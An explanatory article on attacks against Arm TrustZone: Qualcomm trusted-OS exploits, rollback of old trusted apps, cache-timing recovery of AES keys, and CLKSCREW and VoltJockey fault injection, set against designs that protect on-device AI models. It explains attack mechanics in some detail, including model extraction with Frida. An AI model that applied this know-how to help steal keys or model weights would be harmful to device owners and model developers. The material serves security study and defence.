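# Attacks on Arm TrustZone and the protection of AI models on phones: CLKSCREW, cache timing and trusted OS flaws

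## How TrustZone works and why phone models are put in it

Arm TrustZone is a security feature of the processors in most Android phones. It divides the phone into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller operating system. The secure world holds secrets that should stay safe even if an attacker takes over Android, such as encryption keys, fingerprint data and the keys that unlock rented films. An isolated area like this is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. TrustZone arrived in 2003, according to *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization* (Mann, 2018), a post on Arm's blog.

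Between 2015 and 2019, researchers broke through the separation in three ways. They exploited bugs in the secure world's software, timed accesses to the cache memory that both worlds use, and, in an attack named CLKSCREW, drove the processor's clock and voltage outside safe limits until it computed wrongly. Since 2020, a growing number of designs have also put neural networks in the secure world to stop the phone's owner from copying them. These designs rely on the same separation.

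### A model on someone else's phone

A neural network consists of a structure (its layers and how they connect) and weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has both can run an exact copy. A company that runs its model on a server keeps both to itself. If it ships the model inside an app, everyone who installs the app gets a copy, including competitors. Developers still do this because a model on the phone works offline, answers quickly and keeps the user's photos and voice off the network.

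The obvious remedy is encryption, usually with the AES cipher. AES scrambles each 16-byte block of a file in ten or more rounds of substitution and mixing, each of which also uses material from a secret key. The same key decrypts the file, and no practical way is known to decrypt it without the key.

Ordinary processors cannot multiply encrypted weights directly, so an app decrypts the model file before using it, which leaves a plain copy of the weights in the app's memory. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted numbers, but *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a design for running language models inside TrustZone, rejects them because they slow a phone down too much. In *SoK*, a survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), the attacker assumes that a readable copy must eventually appear in memory, however many times a developer encrypts the model.

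For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained a model. In 602 of these, or 41%, the model was stored unencrypted in the app package, so anyone could steal it by downloading and unzipping the app.

The researchers tried a deliberately simple attack on the encrypted models. They ran 82 apps on their own phones and used Frida, a tool that injects code into a running app, to watch the app's memory. By default, they intercepted the call that releases a block of memory and copied the block first, since by then the app has finished decrypting the model. They recognised a model by layer names such as "conv1", or by a block of exactly the same size as the encrypted file. They got the machine-learning function to run in 29 apps and extracted readable models from 18 of them. (The paper gives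 this as 66%; 18 out of 29 is 62%.) Many apps license the same models from the same suppliers, so those 18 extractions exposed models in 347 apps. The attack worked even on a lending app that had encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files into an archive and encrypted the archive again.

The sample of 29 apps is small, and the researchers chose many of the Chinese ones for their popularity, so the 62% figure can't be generalized to all apps. It does show that file encryption failed against an attacker of modest skill. The counts are also old, though Nayan and colleagues still relied on them in 2024. Later tools have done better. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a program named DeMistify automatically extracted models from apps and got 82.73% of them to run.

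Researchers have proposed many defences for AI models on phones, but these defences are little used. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) and found that half of the defences dealt with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Moon, Kim and colleagues report in *ASGARD* (2025) that app makers have not adopted the TrustZone designs because of TrustZone's constraints. The secure world typically gets 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no access to the chips that speed up neural networks, while an eight-billion-parameter language model needs about 8 gigabytes even when compressed. Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in *SoK*, a July 2026 survey, found no widely adopted software that would let a developer run an ordinary model in a TEE without special effort.

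### Two worlds on one processor

TrustZone is attractive because it offers memory that Android itself cannot read. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a processor core is always in one of two states, secure or non-secure, and a single bit in a control register selects between them. Android and its apps run in the non-secure state.

Only the secure monitor, which runs at the processor's highest privilege level, may flip that bit. To reach the secure world, the Android kernel executes a special instruction, the Secure Monitor Call, which makes the processor jump into the monitor. The monitor saves Android's register contents, loads those of the secure world, flips the bit and hands over control; on the way back it does the reverse. It has to save and restore the contents because the two worlds share the core's single set of general-purpose registers. An ordinary app cannot execute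 the instruction and must ask the kernel to do it. The same call also carries routine requests to the phone's firmware. Trusted Firmware-A's *Firmware Design* describes its use for starting a processor core or putting it to sleep.

TrustZone protects memory by marking every read or write that leaves the processor as an access to either the secure or the non-secure address space. Software in the non-secure state can only produce non-secure accesses. The TrustZone Address Space Controller, which sits in front of the main memory, splits the memory into regions and rejects any non-secure access to a secure region. Only secure software can change its settings. The controller applies the same rule to devices that fetch data from memory on their own, such as graphics chips, so Android cannot use one to read secure memory.

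The barrier works in only one direction. Software in the secure world can freely read and write Android's memory, as *MATEE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses. A bug in the secure world is therefore worse than a bug in Android, because an attacker who takes over the secure world's operating system controls the whole phone.

That operating system is the trusted OS. On Qualcomm chips the software is QSEE, the Qualcomm Secure Execution Environment; a well-known open-source one is OP-TEE. It hosts trusted apps, small programs that each do one sensitive job, and it keeps them out of each other's memory much as Android separates ordinary apps. A request to a trusted app takes the following route:

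1. An Android app calls a library, which writes the request into memory that both worlds can read.
2. A driver in the Android kernel makes the Secure Monitor Call.
3. The monitor switches worlds and starts the trusted OS.
4. The trusted OS passes control to the right trusted app, which reads the request, does the work and writes back a reply.

The shared memory has to belong to the normal world, because Android can't access any other kind. Anyone who controls Android can therefore write anything into a request, and Arm warns that secure software must treat every request as possibly malicious.

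### The signature check

None of this would help if an attacker could install their own trusted OS or trusted app. Phones prevent that with digital signatures, commonly RSA signatures, which anyone can check but only the maker can create. The maker multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product *n* with an exponent *e*. Anyone who knows the primes can compute a matching private exponent *d*. Padding aside, the maker computes a short fingerprint *h* of the file and signs it as *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*. The phone accepts the file if *s*^*e* mod *n* equals the fingerprint it computes itself. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can factor *n* and the phone uses the maker's *n* in the check.

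The checks start with a small program in read-only memory on the chip, which nobody can alter. It verifies the next stage of start-up software before running it, and that stage verifies the trusted OS. Full public keys take up too much space on the chip, so the chip often stores only a hash of the maker's key in fuses and uses it to check the full key loaded from flash storage. Trusted apps are often kept in ordinary storage, where Android could replace them, so the trusted OS checks an app's signature each time it loads one and refuses to run it if the check fails.

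A signature shows who made a file, not whether it is up to date, so an old version with a known bug still has a valid signature. For firmware, Arm describes a counter that can only increase, which the phone compares with the firmware's version number at start-up. The counter protects only the files whose versions it covers.

### What the two worlds still share

TrustZone controls which addresses software can read, but the secure and normal worlds take turns on the same cores, and Android's scheduler usually decides when the secure world runs. Arm accepts this, reasoning that Android can then only withhold the service, which leaks nothing. The arrangement also lets an attacker who controls the kernel run code on the same core just before and just after a trusted app.

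Android and the secure world share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Each cache entry is labeled secure or non-secure, and Android cannot read the secure entries. But both kinds of entry compete for the same space. When a trusted app loads data, it pushes some of Android's data out, and Android can detect this because its next access to that data takes longer. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists several published attacks that use this contention. It also covers attacks on the branch target buffer, a table that records where recent jumps in a program led, which the two worlds also share.

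A core also keeps the same clock and voltage supply when it enters the secure state. On many phones, a driver in the Android kernel sets both speed and voltage to save battery. CLKSCREW exploited this weakness, and *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) surveys it across different TEEs. The main memory chips hold secure and normal regions side by side. Rowhammer attacks exploit this layout by accessing some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and they have recovered RSA keys from TrustZone systems.

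### From flash storage to an answer

TZ-LLM, which Wang and colleagues built on a development board with a Rockchip processor, shows one way to store an encrypted model. The flash storage holds the model file, encrypted with a model key, and the model key itself, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects and only the trusted OS can use. According to Arm, such schemes usually rely on a random key that the manufacturer writes into each chip's fuses. This key is different for every chip, so data encrypted with it on one phone can't be decrypted on another.

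Loading begins when an app asks the model a question. Android still manages the files, so its kernel finds a stretch of free memory and reads the encrypted weights into it. The trusted OS then extends the secure region over that memory, so Android can no longer access it. Only then, the trusted app decrypts the weights in place, using a model key that the trusted OS gives to no other trusted app. It also compares checksums in case Android supplied an altered file.

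| Moment | Model key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | Encrypted, in flash | Encrypted, in flash |
| Android reads the file | Readable only inside the secure world | Encrypted, in normal-world memory |
| The controller closes the region | Readable only inside the secure world | Encrypted, in secure memory |
| Decryption and inference | In use inside the secure world | Plain, in secure memory |

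To save time, the system computes the first layers while later ones are still loading. Afterwards it may keep some unencrypted weights in secure memory for the next request, and it erases the rest before giving the memory back. The phone's neural accelerator can read the weights during a secure job, but Android's driver still schedules the accelerator's jobs and manages its frequency.

An attacker can therefore try to steal either the weights or the key. The weights take up gigabytes and are readable only in secure memory. An AES key is only 16 to 32 bytes, and it decrypts the copy of the weights in flash, which the attacker can take away and decrypt offline. An attack that leaks a few bytes at a time is therefore enough to steal the key, although it would be impractical for extracting the weights directly.

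### The attackers

Defenses against model theft should assume that the attacker controls the Android kernel. The attacker could be malware that has exploited a kernel bug, or equally the phone's owner, who has unlocked the device on purpose. Such an attacker can read and change all normal-world memory and storage, send the trusted OS any request, decide when the secure world runs, program the devices that Android manages and, where Android controls them, set the clock and voltage. They cannot read secure memory, reconfigure the memory controller or get unsigned code past the signature check unless one of those protections fails.

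Wang and colleagues design against this attacker, with two large exceptions. They assume the trusted OS has no exploitable flaws, and they exclude side channels such as cache timing because, they say, countermeasures are known. Moon and colleagues, whose system runs models in protected virtual machines, also have little choice but to trust the secure world, because its privileged software can read everything else on the phone.

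A weaker attacker has only an ordinary app with ordinary permissions. The app cannot make a Secure Monitor Call, change the clock or read other apps' memory, but it can time its own memory accesses and send requests to the trusted apps that Android lets it reach. This access is sometimes enough for an attack. *Aster* (2024) describes the earlier Boomerang flaws, in which an app sent a trusted app the address of memory it could not read itself, and the trusted app fetched the contents for it. This attacker is the main worry for someone whose phone holds their bank keys. A model thief rarely faces these limits, because they can buy a phone whose kernel they know how to take over.

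## 2015 to 2017: flaws in Qualcomm's trusted OS and the first cache attacks

An attacker who controls Android can send any request to the secure world, so one trusted app that mishandles a request can let them in. Gal Beniamini, an independent Israeli security researcher, began publishing attacks on Qualcomm's secure-world software in August 2015. In 2016 he combined two flaws into an attack that went from Android to the trusted OS and extracted the keys behind Android's disk encryption.

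### From Android to the trusted OS

The chain began with Widevine, a trusted app that decrypts rented films and comes with phones from many makers. Widevine accepted about 70 commands, and Beniamini found a group of them that Android's own software never sent. One of these commands copied data from the request into a fixed area of the app's memory without checking the length given in the request. An oversized request therefore overwrote the memory that followed, and Beniamini used this to take control of the app.

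The flaw is listed in the public register of security flaws as CVE-2015-6639. Google (2016) rated it critical and released a fix in its January security bulletin. Android lets only a few privileged processes open the driver that communicates with QSEE, so an attacker had to take over one of them first. Qualcomm had found the flaw before Beniamini reported it, but the fix had not reached Google's Nexus phones.

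Control of Widevine was enough to control Android, because QSEE let any trusted app read and change Android's memory. But the hardware blocked Widevine from reading the memory of other trusted apps, and Widevine crashed when it tried.

To get past that barrier, Beniamini used CVE-2016-2431, a flaw in the trusted OS itself. Google received the report in October 2015 and listed the flaw, again as critical, in its May 2016 bulletin (Google, 2016). An attacker who controls the trusted OS has access to every trusted app and its secrets. They can also switch off the hardware that protects secure memory and blow some of the chip's fuses, as Beniamini explained in a post excerpted in *QSEE TrustZone exploitation*.

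### The disk encryption keys

From version 5.0, Android encrypted a phone's storage with a random 128-bit disk key. The phone kept the disk key in flash storage, encrypted in a way that depended on the owner's PIN or password. A PIN alone would have been weak protection. There are only 10,000 four-digit PINs, and a thief could copy the storage and try them all on a fast computer. Android therefore involved KeyMaster, a trusted app that holds cryptographic keys. The Register's *Cracking Android's full-disk encryption is easy on millions of phones* (2016) describes what happened when the owner entered the PIN:

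1. Android scrambled the PIN with scrypt, a deliberately slow function.
2. It sent the result to KeyMaster, together with an encrypted file containing an RSA private key.
3. KeyMaster decrypted the RSA key inside the secure world and used it to sign the scrambled PIN.
4. Android used the signature to compute the key that decrypted the disk key.

Only KeyMaster could decrypt the RSA key, so an attacker had to make every PIN guess on the phone itself, where Android could impose delays and erase the data after too many failures.

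In *Extracting Qualcomm's KeyMaster Keys* (2016), Beniamini reverse-engineered KeyMaster and found a weakness in the third step. Each Qualcomm chip has a secret hardware key that, as far as he knew, no software can read. KeyMaster used two keys computed from the hardware key and some fixed text, one to decrypt the RSA key and one to detect tampering. It kept both in its own memory, where any code that controlled the trusted OS could read them. Beniamini made KeyMaster run a few extra instructions that copied both keys into the memory it shared with Android. He then recovered his own Nexus 6's password, "secret", by guessing on a separate computer.

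The iPhone's chip, by contrast, holds a 256-bit key that only its AES circuit can use. Software can use the circuit to encrypt data but can't read the key, so even an attacker with full control of the software has to make every password guess on the phone. Apple tuned each guess to take about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, trying all 14.8 million (62^4) four-character passwords made of letters and digits takes two weeks, and trying all the six-character ones takes 144 years. An attacker who has the KeyMaster keys from a Qualcomm phone can instead spread the guesses over as many computers as they can afford.

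Fixing the two flaws did not change the keys, so a thief could still copy the encrypted storage, install an older, vulnerable version of the phone's software, extract the keys and start guessing. Changing the fixed text used to derive the keys would not have helped, since an attacker inside KeyMaster could compute keys from any text. Beniamini also pointed out that a phone maker could sign a version of the software that hands over the keys, for instance if the police asked. After talking to Qualcomm, he concluded that a fix might require new hardware. Using the hardware key directly would have endangered the other things it protected, and KeyMaster could not distinguish disk encryption requests from others.

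Beniamini demonstrated the full attack on one phone model. But Duo Security estimated that 57% of all Android devices were vulnerable when he published, down from 60% in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Breaks Android Full Disk Encryption*. Those figures exclude patched phones that an attacker could return to an older software version.

Android has since dropped this scheme. Quarkslab's *Android data encryption in depth* explains that new phones have had to encrypt files individually since Android 10. The mistake can recur wherever secure-world software handles a key in readable form, as TZ-LLM, the language model design described above, does with its model key. A stolen model key would be worse than a stolen KeyMaster key, because the thief would not also need to guess a password.

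### Old trusted apps with valid signatures

A patch helps only if the phone also refuses to load the unpatched version, which still has a valid signature. In July 2017 Beniamini, by then at Google's security research team Project Zero, examined whether phones rejected old versions of trusted apps and found that most did not.

Qualcomm had provided a way to block old versions of trusted apps. Each trusted app's certificate contains a version number, and the chip rejects the app if that number is lower than the one set in the chip's fuses. Beniamini read the version numbers in more than 45 firmware images from Google, Samsung, LG, Motorola and others. In every image but one, all the trusted apps had version 0. Phone makers had shipped fixed apps without raising the number, so the phones still accepted the flawed ones. On a patched Nexus 6, an attacker could save the old Widevine file anywhere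 in storage and load it, and the 2016 attack worked again without any extra privileges.

This neglect had practical reasons. A blown fuse is permanent, and blowing one on a phone already sold is risky. Google also lets owners of its phones install any firmware version, and older versions would stop working if the phone refused their trusted apps. As an alternative to fuses, Qualcomm supported storing version numbers in a protected part of flash storage, with a separate identifier for each app. Some makers gave many of their apps the same identifier, which made it impossible to block just one.

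Samsung's phones with its own Exynos chips used Kinibi, a trusted OS from Trustonic. Before version 400, Kinibi did not check for old versions of apps. Beniamini loaded an outdated fingerprint app on a Galaxy S7 Edge and took over an old one-time password app through a flaw that Samsung had already fixed. Samsung replied that Kinibi 400, which arrived with the Galaxy S8, blocks old versions.

Both systems also lacked defences that were standard elsewhere. Operating systems usually load programs at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker who corrupts memory doesn't know which addresses to target. Kinibi loaded every trusted app at a fixed address. QSEE chose among roughly 500 positions, which gave an attacker an even chance of guessing correctly within 355 tries. A wrong guess only crashed the app, and the attacker could reload it and try again.

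The rollback problem persisted in later phones. Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *Spill the TeA*, collected 35,541 trusted apps from 1,330 firmware images of the five most common vendors and found "severe deficiencies" in how phones block old versions. *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at the 39th congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, still described missing rollback protection as widespread. Designers of model protection schemes who assume that the trusted OS has no exploitable flaws are therefore also relying on the security of every outdated trusted app that the phone will still load.

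### Reading the shared cache

The cache attacks of the same period needed no bug in the secure world because they relied on the two worlds pushing each other's data out of the shared cache. Arm allowed this so that the processor would not have to empty the cache every time it switched between worlds.

A cache stores memory in lines, typically of 64 bytes. The address of a piece of data determines which small group of lines, called a set, can hold it. On the Alcatel One Touch Pop 2, a cheap phone of the time, the larger cache had 512 sets of 16 lines. Two pieces of data that belong in the same set compete for its lines, even if one is secure and the other is not. The Prime+Probe attack uses this competition to find out which sets a trusted app has used:

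1. The attacker finds memory of their own that belongs in the same sets as the data of interest. With control of the kernel, they can look up the necessary addresses.
2. They read this memory, which fills the sets with their own data. This is the "prime" step.
3. They send the trusted app a request. Whenever the app loads data into one of the sets, it can push out some of the attacker's.
4. They read their memory again and time each access, which is the "probe" step. A slow access means that the trusted app probably used that set.
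5. They repeat this for many requests and work out which secret fits the pattern.

The time differences are small but measurable. On the processor Zhang, Sun and colleagues used for the attack described below, reading from the fastest cache took about 90 clock ticks, compared with about 107 for the next level and 311 for main memory.

### From a cache line to an AES key

The cache sets a victim uses reveal which addresses it accesses but not the data stored there, so the attack works only if those addresses depend on the victim's secret. They do in many software versions of AES, which save time by looking up precomputed results in tables. Each table has 256 four-byte entries, or 1,024 bytes, and fills exactly 16 cache lines of 64 bytes if it starts at the beginning of a line.

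In the first round, the program combines each byte *p* of the input with a byte *k* of the key by XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. It uses *p* XOR *k* as the position in the table. Each line holds 16 entries, so the line number, counted from 0, is the top four bits of that position.

Suppose the input byte is 0x3A and the attacker sees that the program used line 7. The position must lie between 0x70 and 0x7F, so its top half is 7. The top half of the input byte is 3, so the top half of the key byte is 3 XOR 7 = 4 (in binary, 0011 XOR 0111 = 0100). The bottom half of the key byte stays unknown because the attacker can't tell which of the line's 16 entries the program used.

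In a real measurement, a single encryption touches most of the 16 lines, because the program reads each table four times in every round. To find the line they want, the attacker keeps one input byte fixed and varies the others. Every encryption then touches that line, while each of the other lines is occasionally left untouched.

Across all 16 key bytes, this gives 64 of the 128 key bits. The remaining 64 bits are too many to guess quickly, so attackers also use the last round, in which each output byte is a table entry XORed with a key byte. For each of the 256 possible values of the key byte, the attacker can calculate which table entry, and therefore which cache line, the program would have used if that value were correct. Over many encryptions, only the correct value consistently gives lines that the program accessed. The attacker can then calculate the original key from the last round's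 key.

In *Cache attacks and countermeasures* (2005), Osvik, Shamir and Tromer had already used cache attacks to recover a full AES key from Linux disk encryption after 800 writes, in 65 milliseconds. Phones seemed harder to attack because their caches replace lines more or less at random and Arm processors don't give ordinary apps an exact clock.

### Attacks on TrustZone

In *ARMageddon*, Lipp, Gruss and colleagues (2016) showed that an app without any permissions can carry out cache attacks on unmodified Android phones. When an app had no better clock, it could measure time accurately enough with a second thread that only counted. They used Prime+Probe against AES in Bouncy Castle, a widely used Java library that runs in the normal world.

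They also tried cache attacks on TrustZone. On the Alcatel phone, they primed the cache, asked KeyMaster to sign something and then probed the cache. Valid and invalid keys left clearly different patterns in cache sets 250 to 320, so they could tell whether a key was valid, but they did not recover any key. They acknowledged that the total running time might also have revealed whether a key was valid. They had no source code for the trusted apps and tried only simple attacks. Still, the experiment showed that information leaks from the secure world to Android on a commercially available phone.

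*TruSpy* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), later published as *TruSense*, went further by recovering a complete 128-bit AES key from the secure world. An attacker with control of the kernel needed 3,000 encryptions and 2.5 seconds, including the analysis. An unprivileged app needed 9,000 encryptions and 14 minutes.

The app was slower because it could not look up where its memory would land in the cache and because its clock was poor. To find pages that matched the AES tables, it checked which of its own pages the encryption disturbed. Reads from the fastest cache averaged 1,745 ticks with a standard deviation of 1,166, compared with 91 and 4 in the kernel. The app spent most of the 14 minutes reading large amounts of memory to push the secure lines out of the cache, because it had no way to identify the addresses that would do this efficiently.

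These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues used a development board with a Cortex-A8, an old single-core processor, rather than a phone. They wrote the secure-world software themselves, using the table-based AES code from OpenSSL 1.0.1f, and they knew where the tables were. When they tested the attack without that knowledge, the app needed about 20,000 encryptions to find the tables. The attacker could also request encryptions at will and measure each one separately.

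A trusted app that decrypts a model file handles far more data than the attack needs, since one gigabyte contains 67 million AES blocks. But the app may process thousands of blocks before it returns to Android. By then it has used every cache line of the AES tables, so an attacker can't learn anything about the key from a single measurement at the end. The attacker would have to measure from another core during the decryption, or interrupt it often.

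### Defences and their costs

The best defence for AES is to stop using tables. Processors with the ARMv8 instruction set can have dedicated AES instructions, which compute each round without memory lookups. For older chips, bit-sliced programs replace the tables with logical operations, and OpenSSL has included one since version 1.0.2. These defences work only if the software uses them. The Alcatel phone had an ARMv8 processor, but the phone's maker had compiled Android for the previous instruction set, and its version of OpenSSL still used tables.

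Emptying the cache at every switch between worlds protects more than AES, but both worlds then have to fetch their data again from slow main memory. Zhang and colleagues warn that the slowdown could be prohibitive, as could the slowdown from running the secure world without a cache. Emptying the cache is not enough on a processor with several cores. The Samsung Galaxy S6 emptied its cache on entering and leaving the secure world, but Lipp and colleagues could still mount the same attack by probing repeatedly while the trusted app was running. Another option is to reserve part of the cache for each program, but this also slows the phone down, and the cache can only be divided into a limited number of parts.

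Android can hinder malicious apps. In March 2016, for example, Google recommended an update that stopped them from looking up physical memory addresses. Such measures don't stop an attacker who controls the kernel, so protection against a phone's owner has to come from the secure world or the hardware.

AES instructions prevent the leak that Zhang and colleagues exploited, but trusted apps also run other code whose memory accesses depend on secrets. In *Hardware-Backed Heist*, Ryan (2019) extracted ECDSA signing keys from Qualcomm's TrustZone. CLKSCREW used cache timing to determine when to disturb the processor.

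## 2017 to 2019: CLKSCREW and the theft of keys from production phones

In *CLKscrew* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo of Columbia University used Android's control of the clock and voltage to cause computing errors in the secure world of a Nexus 6 phone. One error revealed an AES key. Another made the phone load a trusted app that the researchers had signed themselves. Both attacks ran entirely in software, from a malicious driver in the Android kernel.

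### Why a fast clock causes errors

Phones save energy by slowing the processor when it has little to do, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). Power use rises in proportion to the clock frequency and to the square of the voltage, so software lowers both together. *Plundervolt*, an article on a similar attack, explains that a faster clock needs a higher voltage for signals to arrive in time. Chipmakers therefore specify frequency and voltage in pairs.

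A processor holds bits in small circuits called flip-flops, which copy their input at every tick of the clock. Between one flip-flop and the next sits the logic that computes the new value. The result has to reach the second flip-flop before the next tick, which gives this condition:

*T*_clk ≥ *T*_FF + *T*_max_path + *T*_setup + *K*

*T*_clk is the time between clock ticks, and *T*_max_path is the longest time a signal needs to get through the logic. A flip-flop's input must hold steady for a short time *T*_setup before a tick and a short time *T*_FF after it. *K* is a constant of the chip's design.

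If the condition fails, the second flip-flop copies an old value, so a bit that should have changed from 0 to 1 stays 0. An attacker can cause this by raising the frequency, which shortens *T*_clk, or by lowering the voltage, which slows the logic and lengthens *T*_max_path. The Nexus 6's clock ticks every 0.38 nanoseconds at its top advertised speed of 2.65 GHz, and every 0.25 nanoseconds at 3.99 GHz, the speed used in the second attack.

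### Overclocking another core

The Nexus 6 came with 15 approved pairs of frequency and voltage, but the hardware didn't enforce them. The clock frequency is 19.2 MHz times a number that the kernel writes into a register. Writing 138 gives the top advertised speed, but the hardware also accepted 208, which gives 3.99 GHz. To map the real limits, Tang and colleagues set a voltage and raised the frequency until the phone froze or restarted, then repeated this in steps of 5 millivolts. At lower voltages, the phone failed at lower frequencies.

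The attacker's own code runs on the same chip and must keep working. On the Nexus 6, all four cores share one voltage supply, but each has its own clock. The malicious driver therefore sent its request to the secure world from one core, the victim, and ran the attack on another. It turned off interrupts on the victim core, waited for the right moment and briefly raised that core's frequency.

The Nexus 6P and the Pixel also accepted settings outside their approved ranges. Tang and colleagues showed that both phones became unstable, but did not carry out either attack on them.

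### An AES key from one wrong byte

The first attack targeted an app that decrypted 16-byte blocks with a 128-bit AES key kept in the secure world. The attacker could send the app any block but could not read the key.

To find the key, the researchers used differential fault analysis, which compares a correct result with a faulty one for the same input. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. If one byte is wrong at the start of the eighth round, mixing spreads the error to four bytes in that round and to all 16 in the ninth. These errors follow a pattern, because they all come from one byte and the mixing step multiplies it by fixed numbers. The attacker guesses part of the last round's key, undoes that round for both results and checks whether the differences fit the pattern, which rules out most guesses. A method by Tunstall, Mukhopadhyay and Ali uses a single error of this kind to reduce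 the possible keys from 2^128 to about 2^12, or 4,096.

A decryption took about 840,000 clock cycles and its length varied little, so a simple delay loop could time the error to within one round of the target. To cause errors, the researchers raised the frequency to 3.69 GHz. Of about 360 errors they observed, more than 60% affected a single round, and more than half of those corrupted exactly one byte. They needed 20 attempts on average to get the right error. The analysis then took 12 minutes on a four-core processor and left 3,650 candidate keys, which an attacker can test almost instantly.

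Tang and colleagues had no real AES app to attack in the secure world, so they wrote a textbook version and loaded it through a known bug in old firmware. They also had the app report its intermediate results while they searched for the best clock settings. A real attacker would have to find those settings without this help, perhaps by practising on another phone of the same model.

### Loading a self-signed app

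The second attack targeted production code on the Nexus 6, the RSA signature check on trusted apps. An error that changes the maker's modulus *n* during the check may leave the phone using a number that is easy to factor.

As a toy example of how this helps the attacker, suppose the maker's modulus is 3233 = 61 × 53 and the public exponent *e* is 7. An error in one bit turns the modulus into 3235 = 5 × 647. The attacker now needs a private exponent *d* such that 7 × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 647 − 1, which is 1,292. The answer is *d* = 923, because 7 × 923 = 6,461 = 5 × 1,292 + 1.

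To sign a file whose fingerprint is 2, the attacker computes 2^923 mod 3235 = 2338. If the error happens, the phone computes 2338^7 mod 3235, gets 2 and accepts the file. If it doesn't, the phone computes 2338^7 mod 3233, gets 1315 and rejects the file, and the attacker tries again.

The real modulus has 2,048 bits and is the product of two huge primes. A corrupted version is more like a random number, and random numbers often have small factors. Tang and colleagues printed one corrupted modulus that is the product of 3, 283, 3,257 and one very large factor.

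They aimed the error at a routine that reverses the byte order of *n* before the main calculation. The resulting errors looked as if the processor had skipped instructions. In one case, the bytes a7 77 51 1b became a7 77 77 77.

The timing of the error created a complication. Before the routine runs, the phone has already used the correct *n* to compute *r*² mod *n*, where *r* is 2^2048, as a shortcut for later multiplications. The rest of the check therefore mixes the correct modulus with the corrupted one, *n*′, and would reject an ordinary signature *s* made for *n*′. The attacker instead submits a signature *s*′ that satisfies

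*s*′ × (*r*² mod *n*) ≡ *s* × *r*² (mod *n*′)

All the other numbers are known, so finding *s*′ takes one standard calculation.

Hitting the routine with a fault was much harder than hitting an AES round. The routine runs for about 65,000 clock cycles, while checking all of an app's signatures takes more than a billion. The researchers followed the check from another core using Prime+Probe, the cache attack described above. Secure-world code repeatedly pushed their own instructions out of the cache, and they measured the gaps between these evictions. Each signature check began with a very long gap and then a shorter one, and the routine ran soon after. They used a statistical model to calculate from these measurements how much longer to wait before raising the frequency.

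In 6,000 attempts, Tang and colleagues corrupted the modulus 1,153 times and got 805 different wrong values, 38 of which they could factor. An attacker needs only one factorable value that recurs reliably. The team chose one, signed an app for it in advance and repeated the attack until that value appeared, which took 65 attempts on average.

The researchers had again used old firmware with a known bug to see which bytes each error changed. The signature-checking code was the same in the January 2017 version, and the attack itself didn't depend on the bug. A self-signed app would already be inside the secure world, but it would still have to get past the barrier between trusted apps to reach another app's secrets, such as a model key.

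### Why it is hard to fix

Tang and colleagues argued that CLKSCREW has no single, simple fix, because it exploits a series of sensible engineering decisions rather than a bug. They discussed several defences and found problems with each:

| Defence | Objection |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits in the frequency and voltage regulators | Makers learn the safe limits only by testing finished chips, and the limits differ even between chips of the same design. One regulator design also serves several processors. |
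| Separate regulators for the secure world | Both worlds run on the same cores, so switching regulators could be expensive. The secure world would also need its own power management software. |
| Extra circuits that detect or correct errors | The cost in chip area and speed is unclear for ordinary phones. |
| Random delays in secure-world code | These hinder an attacker who relies on a fixed delay, as in the AES attack, but may do little against one who follows the code through the cache. |
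| Repeating sensitive calculations and checking the results | This uses more energy. |

Any limits would also have to cover frequency and voltage together, since a frequency that is safe at one voltage causes errors at another. The energy objection seems weak for signature checks, which a phone runs only when it loads an app, but it is stronger for decrypting gigabytes of model weights.

In 2019, Qiu and colleagues published VoltJockey, which attacked the same phone model by lowering the voltage instead of raising the frequency. All the cores share one voltage supply, but a core with a slow clock tolerates a lower voltage, so an attacker can run their own core slowly and the victim's fast. According to the 2021 survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, VoltJockey recovered an AES key and made the trusted OS load an unsigned app. The success rates were 2.2%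 for the AES attack and 4.6% for the signature attack. Both attacks targeted reference versions of the algorithms, AES and RSA. The researchers never released their code, which makes the results hard to check.

The makers of the affected chips and phones reproduced the CLKSCREW errors within three weeks of Tang and colleagues' report and began working on fixes, but it is unclear what they changed. Intel restricted power management to protect SGX, its own TEE, from similar attacks, and Arm recommended that TrustZone vendors do the same. However, *Do Not Trust Power Management* found no official vendor document confirming that any of them had. There also seems to be no published test of either attack on a recent phone. Both were demonstrated on the Nexus 6, which went on sale in 2014, so they show little about whether current phones are vulnerable.

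The survey calls such restrictions unsustainable because they waste power and leave the underlying cause in place. It also describes a trend toward faster voltage changes, which could make it easier for attackers to place an error precisely. Changing the voltage took about a millisecond on the systems in the early attacks, but researchers have since built regulators that do it in less than a microsecond.

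Restricting DVFS would not stop every attacker who has the phone in hand. Mishra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Breaking Cross-world isolation on ARM TrustZone*, used electromagnetic pulses to load a self-signed trusted app into OP-TEE, the open-source trusted OS. The attack needs equipment next to the chip, but someone trying to copy a model from their own phone can put it there.

### Samsung's key store

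In all the AES attacks described so far, the researchers had chosen or written the code they attacked, and phone makers might have written more secure code. Two later projects examined the key stores of phones on sale, where Android apps keep keys that should never leave the secure world.

Lapid and Wool (2018), in *Navigating the samsung trustzone and cache-attacks on the keymaster trustlet*, reverse-engineered Samsung's version of KeyMaster, which manages these keys. Its AES code used a lookup table, the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues had exploited on their development board. KeyMaster uses this code to encrypt each app's keys with a key of its own before Android stores them, so anyone with that key can decrypt all of them.

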